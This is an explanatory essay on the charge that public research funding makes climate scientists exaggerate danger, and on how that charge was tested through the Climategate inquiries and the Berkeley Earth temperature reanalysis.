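# Does research funding breed alarmism? The accusation in climate science and other risk fields, and how it was tested

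## What does the accusation say, and how can it be tested?

Research on large dangers often depends on public money, and people who study a danger or sell repairs for it stand to receive more of that money when the public worries. Critics have argued for decades that this tempts them to overstate the danger. This accusation is called the alarm charge here. Critics have made it most often against climate scientists, but also against programmers who repaired old software before the year 2000 (the Y2K problem), researchers who reported harm from genetically modified crops, and specialists who estimate the dangers of radiation and nuclear power. It is the reverse of a more familiar worry, that company-funded studies tend to find the company's product safe or effective.

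### The charge in its makers' words

Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the accusation most compactly in "Climate of Fear", a *Wall Street Journal* essay of April 2006. The full text survives in the comments under *Open Thread on Lindzen Op-Ed in WSJ* (2006), a post on RealClimate, a blog that climate scientists run. Lindzen described a triangle in which scientists make ambiguous statements, people with a stake in alarm hype them, and politicians respond to the pressure by funding more research, which yields more statements to hype. He asked who puts money into science "where there is nothing really alarming". As evidence, he cited the growth in federal spending on climate research from a few hundred million dollars a year before 1990 to $1.7 billion, and two Italian professors who had "apparently" lost funding after raising doubts.

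Two years later Lindzen (2008), in *Climate Science*, added a historical explanation. After the Second World War, the US government supported science out of gratitude for radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb. By the end of the 1960s, in Lindzen's view, scientists had come to feel that their support depended on fear, first of the Soviet Union and cancer, and later of environmental damage. That change would reward them for keeping problems open instead of solving them. He offers this as an impression, and allows that funding based on fear may not be corruption in itself, only an opening for it. But he then makes a much more serious accusation, that scientists adjust data, and even theory, to fit the politically desired answer.

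Butos and McQuade (2015) make an economic version of the accusation in *Causes and Consequences of the Climate Science Boom*, which compares a scientific field to a market. Their central term is the "Big Player", an actor large enough to change everyone else's expectations and free of the competition that constrains the others. The usual example in markets is a central bank. In climate science, they say the Big Players are the government agencies that pay for most of the work and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that has assessed climate research since 1988.

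Butos and McQuade argue that funding biases research through researchers' concern for their reputations. A young researcher who mistakenly attacks the accepted hypothesis takes the blame alone, whereas one who mistakenly backs it shares the blame with many others. Attacking it is therefore worth the risk only if the evidence is reliable enough for a dissenter to win the argument, and researchers herd when a Big Player has made the evidence less reliable. Butos and McQuade concede that funding, even when it favours one hypothesis, is a problem only if it sustains work that ordinary scientific criticism would have weeded out.

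This argument is more careful than Lindzen's, and outsiders can check the step it depends on. If they can obtain the temperature data, do their own calculations and reach the same answer, then there is still a reward for successful dissent and the herding explanation no longer has a mechanism. The growth in climate papers and federal funding that Butos and McQuade chart is much less decisive, because governments would also spend more on a real danger.

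Judith Curry, a climate scientist and former head of earth sciences at Georgia Tech, describes the incentives at each level of the funding system in *Is federal funding biasing climate research?* (2015). For a researcher at a large state university, she writes, success more or less equals research dollars, which bring laboratory space, salary and promotion, though at the most prestigious universities the esteem of colleagues counts for more. For the manager of a funding programme, success is a bigger programme and some results that make the news, and for the agency it is a budget that at least does not shrink. That December, in her *Statement to the Subcommittee on Space, Science and Competitiveness* (2015), Curry told US senators that "strong monetary, reputational, and authority interests" reinforced the consensus.

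Curry was blunter with the television journalist John Stossel. Stossel (2023) reports in *The Fake Climate Consensus* that she thinks scientists have an incentive to exaggerate risk in pursuit of "fame and fortune". Her example comes from her own career and involves fame but no grant. After she published a finding that the share of hurricanes in the two strongest categories had doubled, advocacy groups flew her around to meet politicians. Other researchers then found gaps in the data, and she accepted that they were right.

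By 2026 the accusation had been reduced to a single clause, without Lindzen's mechanism. On 16 May, in a post celebrating the retirement of a high-emissions scenario used in climate modelling, President Trump accused Democrats of using climate activism to "fund BILLIONS into their bogus research programs" (reproduced in full in McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*).

Climate scientists writing at RealClimate in 2006 answered that there was no evidence at all that alarmism improves anyone's chances of a grant, and that continuing uncertainty drives funding decisions. One reply to Lindzen at RealClimate (2006) added that the most worried scientists were publicly asking for money for carbon-free energy and fuel efficiency, not for more climate research. If uncertainty drives funding, a scientist who wants the grants to continue has a reason to call the question open, yet Curry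 accuses climate scientists of making it sound closed. Neither Lindzen's essay nor the blog's short answer offered any figures on which proposals win funding.

### Who pays for climate research

In the United States, a federal agency such as the National Science Foundation or NASA publishes a call for proposals. Scientists apply, other scientists assess the applications (peer review), and a programme officer at the agency makes the final choice. The money goes to the university and covers equipment, travel, data collection, laboratory space and the wages of a team. Recipients must justify and report their spending. Park (2025), in *Fact brief*, estimates that a three-year grant of $400,000 might pay a scientist less than $17,000 a year, or about an eighth of the grant over the three years.

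The university also takes a share of the grant. Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in Cato Unbound (2013) that a typical public university adds a 50% overhead charge to the salaries and benefits in a grant, and a private one as much as 70%. He argued that this made universities wards of the federal government. Lindzen likewise argues that administrators who depend on this overhead press for more and larger grants. They probably do, but a university collects the same overhead on a grant to study natural climate cycles, so the pressure is for big grants whether or not their subject is frightening.

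Climate scientists' salaries are modest. Skeptical Science's *Climate scientists would make more money in other careers* quotes figures from about 2011 for the geosciences department at Penn State, where the average tenured professor earned around $120,000 and a new hire a little under $70,000. Park gives an average of $90,000 for a US climate researcher, a rough figure based on job sites. These salaries rebut the idea that people enter the field to get rich, but not Curry's version, in which the reward is a laboratory and a career. Someone whose job ends when the grant ends has a strong motive to win another, even if the salary is small.

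As for the national total, it depends enormously on what one counts. Butos and McQuade collect the main US figures, drawing on the Congressional Research Service and the American Association for the Advancement of Science:

| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| just under $2.5 billion | 2011 | the US Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across 13 agencies |
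| about $16.1 billion | 2011 | a much wider count of climate-related research and development |
| $1.7 billion, rising to $5.8 billion | per year, 2001 to 2013 | clean-energy technology |
| $110.9 billion | 2001 to 2013 in all | all federal climate programmes, technology included |
| $145.3 billion | 2001 to 2013 in all | the same, plus tax breaks and subsidies |

The two figures for 2011 differ more than sixfold. The larger totals are more useful for making the accusation, but they mostly don't go to people who study whether the climate is warming. At the 2011 rate, thirteen years of the coordinated research programme would cost about $32 billion, less than a third of the $110.9 billion. Butos and McQuade themselves warn that the departmental budgets overstate the research. For instance, the Department of Energy's science office listed about $4.6 billion in 2013, mostly for physics with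 little bearing on climate. Even the narrow figure includes NASA's share, much of which goes on satellites, and satellite contractors get the same fee whatever the instruments measure.

### Four claims in one

Accusations of alarmism usually combine four claims: that researchers invent or distort data, that funders choose alarming projects and alarmist researchers, that authors and press offices report selectively, and that whole fields settle on frightening assumptions. Any one of these could be true of a scientist without the others, and each would leave different evidence.

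If researchers distort the data, an outsider who starts from the raw measurements should find a smaller danger, and the original team's corrections should tend to make the danger look larger. This is the most serious of the four claims and also the easiest to refute, because outsiders can check the published result against the measurements.

Funders' choices could bias the research literature without anyone being dishonest. Henry Payne of *National Review*, quoted by Skeptical Science, holds that government and foundation money goes "only toward research that advances the warming regulatory agenda". If so, every funded paper might pass an audit, but the literature as a whole would still mislead because research pointing the other way had gone unfunded. There should then be neglected questions, good proposals from dissenters that reviewers rejected, and different results in research paid for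 by others. Curry writes that scientists and agencies succeed by aligning themselves with the political imperatives of the day. If that is right, American findings should become less alarming when a government hostile to climate policy controls the budget.

Selective reporting happens later, after the research is done. Its best-known form is publication bias, the tendency for striking or statistically significant results to be published more often than results that show no effect. This makes the average published effect larger than the average effect researchers found, and it can happen without any influence from funders, since editors and authors both like striking results. Hype is the related habit of claiming more in an abstract or press release than the study shows. Readers can detect it by comparing those claims with the full paper.

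Frightening assumptions are harder to spot, because the calculations that use them can be correct. A study of crop losses in 2100 has to assume a path for future emissions. If the whole field adopts an extreme path and then describes the result as what will happen, an auditor who reruns the model will confirm every number. Someone can find the fault only by comparing the assumed path with where emissions are heading.

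The most systematic breakdown of the accusation comes from two of its proponents, Wojick and Michaels (2015), in *Is the Government Buying Science or Support?*, a Cato Institute working paper. They define funding-induced bias as any scientific activity in which the prospect of funding influences the result in a way that benefits the funder. They list fifteen places where it could enter, including the agency's budget, the call for proposals, peer review and newspaper coverage, and describe how a small bias at each stage could add up to a large one. They say this sort of bias is often not dishonest. For some stages they suggest measurements, such as counting the words of hype that appear in a press release but not in the paper it describes.

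But they make no specific allegation, and report that hardly anyone had studied bias from federal money. So nearly a decade after Lindzen's essay, two people sympathetic to the charge were describing it as a research programme that nobody had yet carried out. They also suggest that the strongest evidence of bias may be specific allegations of it, which cannot be right, because a field with as many political opponents as climate science attracts plenty of allegations whether or not the bias exists.

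A conflict of interest is a financial or other interest that could sway a researcher's judgement, so having one does not show that the judgement was swayed. Curry reprints a complaint by the British climate sceptic Christopher Monckton about a commentary on the US Environmental Protection Agency's planned carbon rules. By Monckton's count, four of its authors had received about $46 million in grants from the agency, and the commentary declared no competing financial interests. Curry thought this a clear conflict of interest and compared it with the $1.2 million that the sceptic Willie Soon had received over a decade. She has a fair point about disclosure, but funding alone does not show that either the commentary or Soon was wrong. That would take evidence of sponsorship bias, an association between who pays for studies and what the studies find, which has to be measured across a whole body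 of studies.

### Five kinds of test

Independent reanalysis is the most direct test. People outside the original group reanalyze the same data or a wider set. This works well for detecting distorted data, but it depends on access, so refusing to share data with critics does great damage even when the data are sound. Reanalysis reveals little about which studies a funder chose to pay for.

Replication goes further and repeats the study with new data to see whether the result recurs. It tests the accusation of alarmism best when the replication's funder would have preferred the opposite result. If the alarming result recurs anyway, funding is a poor explanation for it. If it doesn't recur, the reason is less clear, because the new funder's money may have biased the replication instead.

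Comparing forecasts with outcomes can detect exaggeration whatever its cause, because a prediction will overshoot whether the exaggeration came from distorted data, a biased funder or a bad assumption. A single miss means little. Honest forecasters err in both directions, so the sign of exaggeration is a run of forecasts that overstate the danger. Climate forecasts also depend on how much carbon dioxide people go on to emit, so a model can get the physics right and still miss because it assumed the wrong emissions. A fair comparison therefore puts the actual emissions into the model. The main drawback of this test is the wait, which can be decades for a climate projection.

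Comparing results by funder means gathering many studies of the same question, sorting them by who paid, and seeing whether the answers differ. Researchers who study industry sponsorship rely on this method, but the accusers' own premise makes it hard to apply to climate science. Michaels, writing in Cato Unbound, calls the federal government virtually the sole provider of research funding in the field, and if that is true, there are almost no other studies to compare with the ones it funds. Studies funded by other countries' governments partly solve this problem, since some of those governments depend on income from oil and gas and do not want research to show that burning them is dangerous.

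The last test compares places that acted against a danger with places that did not. It matters most for dangers that somebody tried to prevent, because if the repair works, nothing happens and the warning looks foolish afterwards. This difficulty is sometimes called the prevention paradox. A country or firm that ignored the warning shows what happens without the repair. If it suffers no more harm than those that acted, the warning was probably too strong, unless it benefited from their repairs. This test can be applied to Y2K, where countries and firms can be compared, but not to climate change, because everybody shares one atmosphere.

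## Did the Climategate emails show data bent to produce warming?

The claim that climate scientists distort data got its most public test after November 2009, when about 1,000 private emails from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) appeared on the internet. CRU, an institute at the University of East Anglia in England, had about 16 staff at the time and compiled one of the main records of land temperature. Police later concluded that someone had broken into its server remotely, but they never found out who. The emails came out a few weeks before the Copenhagen summit, where governments were to negotiate climate policy. The affair became known as Climategate.

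Critics accused CRU's scientists of manipulating temperature data, keeping opponents out of journals and IPCC reports, and withholding data from anyone who might find fault with it. Some critics also alleged a financial motive. Jim Sensenbrenner, a Republican congressman, told the House of Representatives that the emails showed suppression and manipulation "inspired by ideology, condescension and profit".

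The university asked Sir Muir Russell, a retired senior civil servant, to lead the most extensive of the British inquiries. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) counted 1,073 main emails from 1996 to 2009, less than 0.3% of the material on the server. They tried to examine the rest but gave up, partly because the police investigation was still under way. They presumed that whoever released the emails had picked them to support a point of view. If so, the emails are a fairly good place to look for the worst that CRU's scientists did in that period, but a poor guide to how they normally behaved.

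### "Hide the decline"

The most notorious email is about a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years. Few thermometer readings exist from before about 1850, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies, which are natural records that vary with temperature, such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. For tree rings, they drill out a core and measure the width and density of each ring. They work out statistically how the rings relate to temperature in the years that also have thermometer readings, then apply that relationship to the older rings.

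Tree rings are a reliable guide to past temperatures only if the relationship between the two stays the same, and for some trees it hasn't. Keith Briffa, CRU's tree-ring specialist, used ring-density data that imply temperatures fell after about 1960, although thermometers show they rose. This mismatch, which researchers call divergence, does not occur in all tree-ring series, and in 2010 nobody could fully explain it.

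In November 1999 Phil Jones, the director of CRU, was preparing a graph for the cover of the World Meteorological Organization's annual climate statement. He told colleagues that he had used "Mike's Nature trick", referring to Michael Mann, an American climate scientist who had published a temperature reconstruction in *Nature* the year before. Jones had added real temperatures to each series from 1981 onwards, and to Briffa's from 1961, "to hide the decline".

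In other words, he cut off Briffa's reconstruction at 1960, before it declined, added thermometer readings from that point on, and drew the two as a single line. He extended the other reconstructions in the same way from 1980. The cover showed lines climbing to the end of the century, and nobody could have known from it that the last stretch came from thermometers or that one set of tree data showed a decline.

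The decline was in the tree-ring estimates, and measured temperatures had not fallen. Jones told Russell's team that by "trick" he meant a good way of dealing with something, and that leaving out the anomalous ring data was justified if the aim was to show the most likely course of temperatures. Stephen McIntyre, a Canadian blogger and one of CRU's most persistent critics, called the same procedure "merely the deletion of inconvenient data after 1960".

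Russell and colleagues did not object in principle to cutting a series short or splicing two kinds of data. But they found the figure misleading, because neither the graph nor its caption made clear that Jones had done both. The caption listed tree rings and other proxies "along with historical and long instrumental records", without indicating where one replaced the other. By contrast, they defended a cruder adjustment that Briffa had made in 1992, when he raised the density values after 1750 to match the ring widths. He privately called this a "bodge", but he had described it fully in the published paper.

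The graph obscured a doubt about medieval temperatures. If tree rings failed to reflect the warmth of the late twentieth century, for reasons nobody knows, they may also have failed to reflect warmth around the year 1000. That would weaken the claim that recent decades were the warmest in a millennium, but not the evidence that the world is warming now, which comes from thermometers. In terms of the alarmism charge, this is a fairly bad case of selective reporting. CRU's papers discussed the divergence openly, so Jones was not hiding it from specialists, but the graph appeared on the cover of an annual climate statement, whose readers are mostly not specialists.

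The IPCC printed a similar figure in its 2001 assessment. In the 2007 assessment, on which Briffa was a lead author, the chapter discussed divergence at length, and Russell and colleagues did not find its graph misleading. Some of the leaked emails also show Briffa resisting exaggeration. In 2006 he wrote to a fellow author, "Let us not try to over egg the pudding," and asked him not to let colleagues push them beyond what they knew to be right.

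### Two days of programming

The more serious accusation was that CRU had manufactured the recent warming by adjusting thermometer readings. Some adjustment is unavoidable. If a weather station moves from a valley to a hilltop, its readings drop abruptly, and that drop has to be corrected because it is unrelated to the climate. In the latest version of its land record, CRU had adjusted readings from 298 of 4,138 stations, or about 7%.

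Russell's team tested the accusation by building their own temperature record. They downloaded station data from two American archives, the Global Historical Climatology Network (GHCN) and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). For each station with at least ten years of good data between 1955 and 1995, they calculated the normal temperature for each month and how far every reading departed from it. They averaged these departures within boxes spanning five degrees of latitude and longitude, and then across the boxes, so that regions with many stations would not dominate the result. They wrote the program, a few hundred lines long, in less than two days and needed nothing from CRU.

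They ran it on three sets of data, first with every usable station and then with only the stations they could match to CRU's list:

| Data | Adjusted? | Stations in the set | Matched to CRU's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GHCN | no | 7,280 | 3,722 |
| GHCN | yes, by its own compilers | 4,771 | 2,962 |
| NCAR | no | 4,646 | 1,957 |

All three curves came out very close to CRU's. If CRU had invented the warming, the unadjusted data should have shown less of it, and they didn't. CRU's corrections also lowered temperatures about as much as they raised them. CRU supplied its own check, first undoing the adjustments and then dropping the 298 stations altogether, and neither change made a significant difference. That check deserves less weight because it came from the accused, but it agrees with the team's own result.

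Russell and colleagues showed that CRU's adjustments did not create the trend, and that an outsider could obtain the data and repeat the work. They made no judgement on whether any of the four curves correctly represents global temperature. They also did not examine whether CRU had allowed enough for influences other than climate, whether the fall in the number of stations after 1991 mattered, or whether averaging in boxes was the best method. All four curves rest on largely the same thermometers, so if towns had grown up around many of the stations and warmed them, all four would show the false warming. Berkeley Earth, a project that sceptics partly paid for, later took up these questions.

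Critics had already challenged a 1990 paper by Jones and his co-authors on the effect of urban growth on temperature records. The paper used Chinese stations that had supposedly moved rarely, if at all. In 2007 Douglas Keenan argued that this was untrue and accused one of the co-authors, Wei-Chyung Wang, of fraud. Wang's university investigated and rejected the accusation. Jones conceded that some stations probably had moved and that the loss of the records was not acceptable. In 2008 he and two colleagues published a new analysis, in which the stations' exact locations made no difference to the result for 1954 to 1983. This supports the paper's result, though a check by the original author is a weaker test than one by an outsider.

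### Refusals and deletions

Russell and colleagues concluded that the "rigour and honesty" of CRU's scientists were not in doubt. But they also found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness", and blamed both the scientists and the university for it.

The list of weather stations is the clearest example. CRU had published the list for the first version of its record in 1986 but not for the roughly 1,000 stations it added later, and critics had been asking for it since 2002. After a formal request in January 2007, the university replied that the raw data were available from public archives. That was true, but it did not identify the stations CRU had used. The applicant complained that he had been pointed to two huge piles of data and told that what he wanted was in there somewhere. He got the list in October, after an appeal and several reminders. Jones had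 once asked another critic why he should share the data "when your aim is to try and find something wrong with it".

The university logged seven formal requests about CRU between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2009, then received about 60 in five days. These were evidently part of a campaign, since one applicant had left in the template's instruction to insert the names of five or so countries. Russell and colleagues recognised that such a campaign could overwhelm a small institute, but thought CRU had helped bring it on by being unhelpful earlier.

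The emails about deletion are worse. In February 2005 Jones wrote of two critics that if they ever learned of Britain's Freedom of Information Act, "I think I'll delete the file rather than send to anyone". On 29 May 2008 he asked Mann to delete any emails he had exchanged with Briffa about the 2007 IPCC report, and said others would do the same. That December he wrote that he had "deleted loads of emails" about two months earlier. Russell and colleagues saw "clear incitement" to delete emails, and evidence that CRU's scientists might have deleted some so that later requests could not obtain them. They saw no evidence that anyone had tried to delete material already requested.

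None of this suggests that the temperature record was wrong. The secrecy was unnecessary, because most of the raw data were already public and the result held up. But it gave critics some reason to suspect that CRU had something to hide.

### Were the inquiries independent?

Several other bodies investigated as well, with narrower or different remits:

| Inquiry | Reported | Remit |
|---|---|---|
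| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee | March 2010 | what the emails meant for the integrity of research, whether Russell's remit was adequate, and how independent the international temperature records were |
| Panel under Lord Oxburgh, set up by the university | April 2010 | whether CRU had interpreted its data honestly, judged mainly from eleven publications |
| Pennsylvania State University | February and June 2010 | Mann's conduct |
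| US Environmental Protection Agency | July 2010 | petitions claiming that the emails undermined the scientific basis for regulating greenhouse gases |
| Inspector General of the US Department of Commerce | February 2011 | how the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had dealt with the emails, and whether they showed wrongdoing |
| Inspector General of the US National Science Foundation | August 2011 | accusations of research misconduct against Mann |

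None of the inquiries found that anyone had fabricated data. The sceptical blogger Andrew Montford (2010), in *The Climategate Inquiries*, argued that the British inquiries and the one at Penn State were too hasty and too friendly to the accused to settle anything. His publisher was the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a think tank critical of mainstream climate science whose academic advisers included Lindzen, so he was not neutral either. But many of his complaints are about facts that others can check.

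Montford's case against the Oxburgh panel is strong. The panel said it had chosen CRU's papers on the advice of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Montford used correspondence, some of it released under the Freedom of Information Act, to argue that the university had chosen them and apparently cleared the list with Jones. The president of the Royal Society had consulted one expert, who said he did not know CRU's work. Many of the papers that critics had attacked were not on the list. The panel kept no transcripts, and its report filled five small pages. The university had told Parliament that the panel would reassess CRU's science, but Oxburgh later said it could not have done so in the time available, so citing the panel as confirmation of CRU's results claims more than he did.

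Montford objected mostly to who sat on Russell's review and whom it interviewed. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, resigned from the panel after it emerged that he had told Chinese television that the scientists had behaved as researchers should. Geoffrey Boulton, a geologist, stayed on, although he had worked for 18 years, until 1986, in the university department to which CRU belongs, and had signed a petition affirming that humans were causing global warming. No known critic of CRU sat on the panel. Apart from two IPCC editors, the police and the information regulator, its members spoke only to university staff. McIntyre and other critics sent written submissions, but the panel did not question them in person or let them answer what CRU had said.

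These criticisms don't undermine the thermometer test, because nobody has to trust Boulton or Russell to accept it. The program was available for anyone to download and run, according to an announcement dated 26 October 2010 on the University of East Anglia's page about the review. The data are in archives that CRU does not control, and a sceptic can also write another program. The findings against CRU also stand, since a panel that favoured the university would have had no reason to invent a misleading graph or a pattern of secrecy.

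The findings that cleared the scientists of personal misconduct are less secure, and the one on deleted emails looks wrong. According to Montford, the panel never asked witnesses whether they had deleted any. Yet in May 2008, the month Jones asked Mann to delete the emails about the IPCC report, an engineer named David Holland had formally requested Briffa's correspondence on the same subject. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, published a decision on Holland's case on the day Russell reported. He wrote that the emails were prima facie evidence of an offence, but he could not investigate because the six-month limit for prosecution had passed. Mann has said he deleted nothing and does not think Jones did either.

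CRU was also accused of trying to shut out its opponents. In 2004 Jones wrote that he and a colleague would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". Russell and colleagues cleared him partly because large teams write these reports and no single author controls the text. That shows he could not have excluded a paper alone, but it is weak evidence of whether he tried.

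Whether tree-ring data were selected to produce warming remains an open question. According to Montford, a series from the Polar Urals in Russia showed a cool eleventh century when CRU published it in 1995, but new samples available by 1999 would have shown a prominent warm period instead. Briffa did not update the series, and in a 2000 paper he added one from nearby Yamal that rose steeply in the twentieth century. Russell and colleagues answered that critics would have to show that the alternative series was more representative, that the difference mattered, and that changing it would alter the overall picture from the combined reconstructions. Nobody had shown them this, and Yamal appeared in only four of the twelve reconstructions in the 2007 IPCC report, with a fifth in dispute. Their standard is reasonable for an accusation of misconduct, but the review team ran no test on the tree-ring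 data comparable to its test of the thermometer data, so there is much less evidence about whether the selection biased the results.

### The question nobody asked

No inquiry's remit covered the profit motive that Sensenbrenner had alleged. The leaked emails contain a version of that accusation. In 2003 Chris de Freitas, an editor at the journal *Climate Research*, accepted a paper in which Willie Soon and a co-author disputed that recent warmth was unusual. When CRU scientists attacked the decision, de Freitas replied that CRU had "a large stake in climate change research funding" and that he understood this funding paid most of its staff.

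He was right about the salaries. Russell and colleagues found that for most of CRU's history everyone but the director had depended on grants, mainly from British research councils, the European Union and the US Department of Energy. By 2010 CRU had the equivalent of 3.5 permanent posts. Its scientists therefore had the incentive that Curry describes, yet their temperature record matched what outsiders got from unadjusted data. The misleading graph is at least a distortion that money could explain, but a wish for a tidy picture would explain it equally well.

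Russell's team sent CRU a long list of questions about tree rings, adjustments, peer review and data access, but none about whether dependence on grants had affected its work. The team published the list for comment, and none of the roughly 100 submissions it received suggested that the list was fundamentally misdirected. The team did examine how the university administered research money, because a Russian tree-ring researcher had asked in 1996 for transfers of no more than $10,000 at a time to personal accounts, to avoid tax. It found a $5,000 payment from 1998 properly entered in the university's ledger, but the university had destroyed nearly all its records from the mid-1990s.

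The American inquiries dealt with grants only briefly. The Commerce Department's investigators noted two cases in which NOAA had given CRU money, and NOAA said it had supported workshops on climate forecasting. Penn State's committee took Mann's success in winning grants as proof that he met the highest standards of his profession. But if funders did favour alarming research, as the critics allege, winning grants would not prove that he met those standards.

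## What did a temperature record partly paid for by sceptics find?

Russell's team had shown that CRU's adjustments did not create the warming, but the curves they compared used mostly the same thermometers and so might contain the same errors. Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know whether they did. In early 2010 he and his daughter Elizabeth founded Berkeley Earth, a project to recalculate land temperatures from scratch and answer the sceptics' main objections.

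Muller had sympathised with the critics for years. Stephen McIntyre recalled in *First Thoughts on BEST* (2011) that Muller had written favourably about his work in 2004 and encouraged him afterwards. Climategate deepened the distrust. Muller told BBC News, as quoted in The Register's *Massive study concludes*, that he was deeply concerned that CRU "had concealed discordant data".

His doubts were fairly narrow, though. In his *Statement to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* (Muller, 2011), he told the US House of Representatives that the groups behind the existing records had done excellent work. Later that year he told the Associated Press that greenhouse gases "could have a disastrous impact on the world" (Borenstein, *Skeptic finds he now agrees global warming is real*). After the results came out, many sceptics said, with some justification, that Muller had never really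 been one of them.

### A quarter of the money

By March 2011 the project had received $623,087, which Muller itemised for the committee:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | $188,587 |
| Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation | $150,000 |
| Bill Gates's fund for climate and energy research | $100,000 |
| William K. Bowes, Jr. Foundation | $100,000 |
| Ann & Gordon Getty Foundation | $50,000 |
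| Lee and Juliet Folger Fund | $20,000 |
| Private individuals | $14,500 |

Journalists and bloggers often shortened this to "Koch-funded", though the Koch foundation gave 24% of the total, less than the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory. *Koch-funded study finds 2.5°F warming of land since 1750 is manmade* (2013) calls the foundation the single biggest funder, but it was only the biggest private one. The laboratory's share came from the US Department of Energy, according to *Financial Support* (2012), a private blog's copy of the project's donor page. The largest contributor was therefore the federal government, whose funding Lindzen and others blame for alarm. The same copy lists a second round of $400,000 with nothing from Koch, so the foundation may have paid for little of the later work on what caused the warming, the subject of the 2013 headline.

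Charles Koch, the source of a quarter of the funding, had good reason to welcome a lower figure for warming. He and his brother ran a large company with oil interests, and he was a major funder of sceptic groups. But the grant was unrestricted, and Berkeley Earth says its donors had no influence over its methods or what it published. This weakens the popular account, in which the result is credible because the team defied its funder.

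The money did change the reward for dissent. Butos and McQuade think climate scientists herd because a lone dissenter risks too much. Muller already had a reputation in physics, a donor who would have been pleased by a lower estimate of warming, and an invitation from a Republican-led committee to tell Congress what he was finding. If the existing records exaggerated the warming, few people were better placed to gain by saying so.

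Many people expected Muller to savage mainstream climate science. KQED's *On the Capitol Hill Climate Hotseat* reports that bloggers attacked the project over its Koch money weeks before the hearing, and that some people suspected Republicans had picked him to do so. They inferred the study's result from its funder, as do people who say research funding breeds alarmism, and they were wrong.

### Four objections to the thermometers

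Berkeley Earth reanalysed the temperature record using a different method and many more stations than earlier analyses. This was the nearest thing to a strict replication, since nobody can measure past temperatures again.

Sceptics suspected that the existing groups had picked stations that showed warming. CRU, NASA and NOAA had used between 4,500 and 8,500 of roughly 39,000 available stations. Muller saw that this selection could mislead even without dishonesty, because analysts prefer long records, and a station with a long record may have started on the edge of a town that has since grown around it. For a first trial, the team drew about 2% of the stations at random and made no corrections. The sample still showed land temperatures rising by about 0.7 °C after 1957, much as the earlier groups had reported. Muller told the committee that the agreement had surprised the team.

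The later versions used nearly 37,000 stations. In *A new release from Berkeley Earth Surface Temperature*, two participants, Mosher and Hausfather, report that the team also ran the calculation using only stations that CRU and NASA did not use, and the results matched. This test deals with the problem of shared thermometers better than anything in Russell's inquiry. It also answers Fred Singer, a physicist and veteran sceptic, who complained in a letter posted by the Independent Institute that the project had included the same stations as "the Climategate people".

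The second objection was that many thermometers stand in bad places. Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman who runs a sceptical blog, had organised a survey of 1,009 stations in the main US network. About 70% stood within ten metres of an artificial heat source, or right next to one. By official standards, readings at such sites could be wrong by 2 °C or even 5 °C, far more than the warming the network was supposed to detect.

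Watts gave the team his station rankings before he published them. *Earth Atmospheric Land Surface Temperature and Station Quality in the United States*, a 2011 draft by Muller, Curry and colleagues, compared the 705 bad stations with the 304 better ones. The bad stations showed less warming by 0.014 ± 0.028 °C per century, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The team counted middling stations among the better ones, which if anything helped the sceptics' case, because the middling stations showed the least warming.

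The likely explanation is that a thermometer beside a car park reads too high by the same amount every year, which raises the recorded temperature but does not change the trend unless the surroundings change. The test covers only the United States, because nobody had ranked stations elsewhere.

City heat is a more serious worry, because cities grow. Tokyo has warmed by almost 2 °C per century more than the rest of Japan. Cities cover less than 1% of the globe, yet 27% of the stations in the archive that the earlier groups mostly relied on are in cities of more than 50,000 people. In *Influence of Urban Heating on the Global Temperature Land Average*, Wickham, Rohde and colleagues (2013) used a satellite map to find stations with no built-up area within a tenth of a degree of latitude or longitude (roughly ten kilometres). Of the 36,869 stations, 15,594 were "very rural" in this sense. The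 team calculated the land average from these alone, then from all the stations, and subtracted one from the other.

If cities had inflated the record, the average from all stations should have risen faster than the average from rural stations alone. Between 1950 and 2010 it rose more slowly, by 0.10 ± 0.24 °C per century (95% confidence). That range still allows a small urban effect of up to 0.14 °C per century, compared with total land warming of 1.9 °C per century over the same period. The result was almost the same when the team moved the boundary to 10 or 25 kilometres.

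Ross McKitrick, an economist, and Patrick Michaels had reached a very different conclusion. They found that local warming was correlated with social and economic conditions, and estimated that these might account for half of the warming trend between 1980 and 2002. Wickham and colleagues point out that the population figures behind this work mistakenly spread each country's population evenly over its territory, giving the Gobi Desert as many people as Beijing and parts of Antarctica the population of England. They did not rerun the analysis with correct figures, so they did not establish how much of the effect would remain. But the rural stations are a more direct test.

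When a station moves or gets a new thermometer, other groups estimate the resulting jump in its readings and adjust for it, sometimes by hand. Berkeley Earth's program splits the record at the jump and treats the two pieces as separate stations, so nobody has to decide how many tenths of a degree to add or subtract. Mosher and Hausfather say that the program cut each record an average of 3.9 times, producing 179,928 fragments. It then combined the fragments using kriging, a statistical method that estimates the temperature at any point from the stations around it, and gave erratic records less weight. Where a source offered both raw and adjusted readings, the team used the raw ones.

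This still involves some adjustment. The program finds many of the breaks by comparing a station with its neighbours, so it would miss a slow false warming that affected a whole region. The comparison with rural stations checks for the most obvious cause of such a warming. Because the program applied the same rules everywhere, nobody could have adjusted individual stations to get a preferred answer.

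### How much warming, and from what

*A New Estimate of the Average Earth Surface Land Temperature* (Rohde, Muller and colleagues, 2012) found that the land had warmed by 0.90 ± 0.05 °C from the 1950s to the 2000s (95% confidence). *BEST* (Payne, 2012), published by the climate news site Carbon Brief, reported that the existing records showed between 0.81 and 0.93 °C of warming over the previous 50 years. Berkeley Earth's estimate was near the top of that range. If the existing records had been inflated, they should have shown more warming than Berkeley Earth found. All these figures are for land, which warms faster than the sea, so the whole planet had warmed by less.

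The team also extended the record back to 1753 and estimated about 1.5 °C of warming over 250 years. That figure is much less certain, because the few stations from before 1850 were mainly in the Northern Hemisphere.

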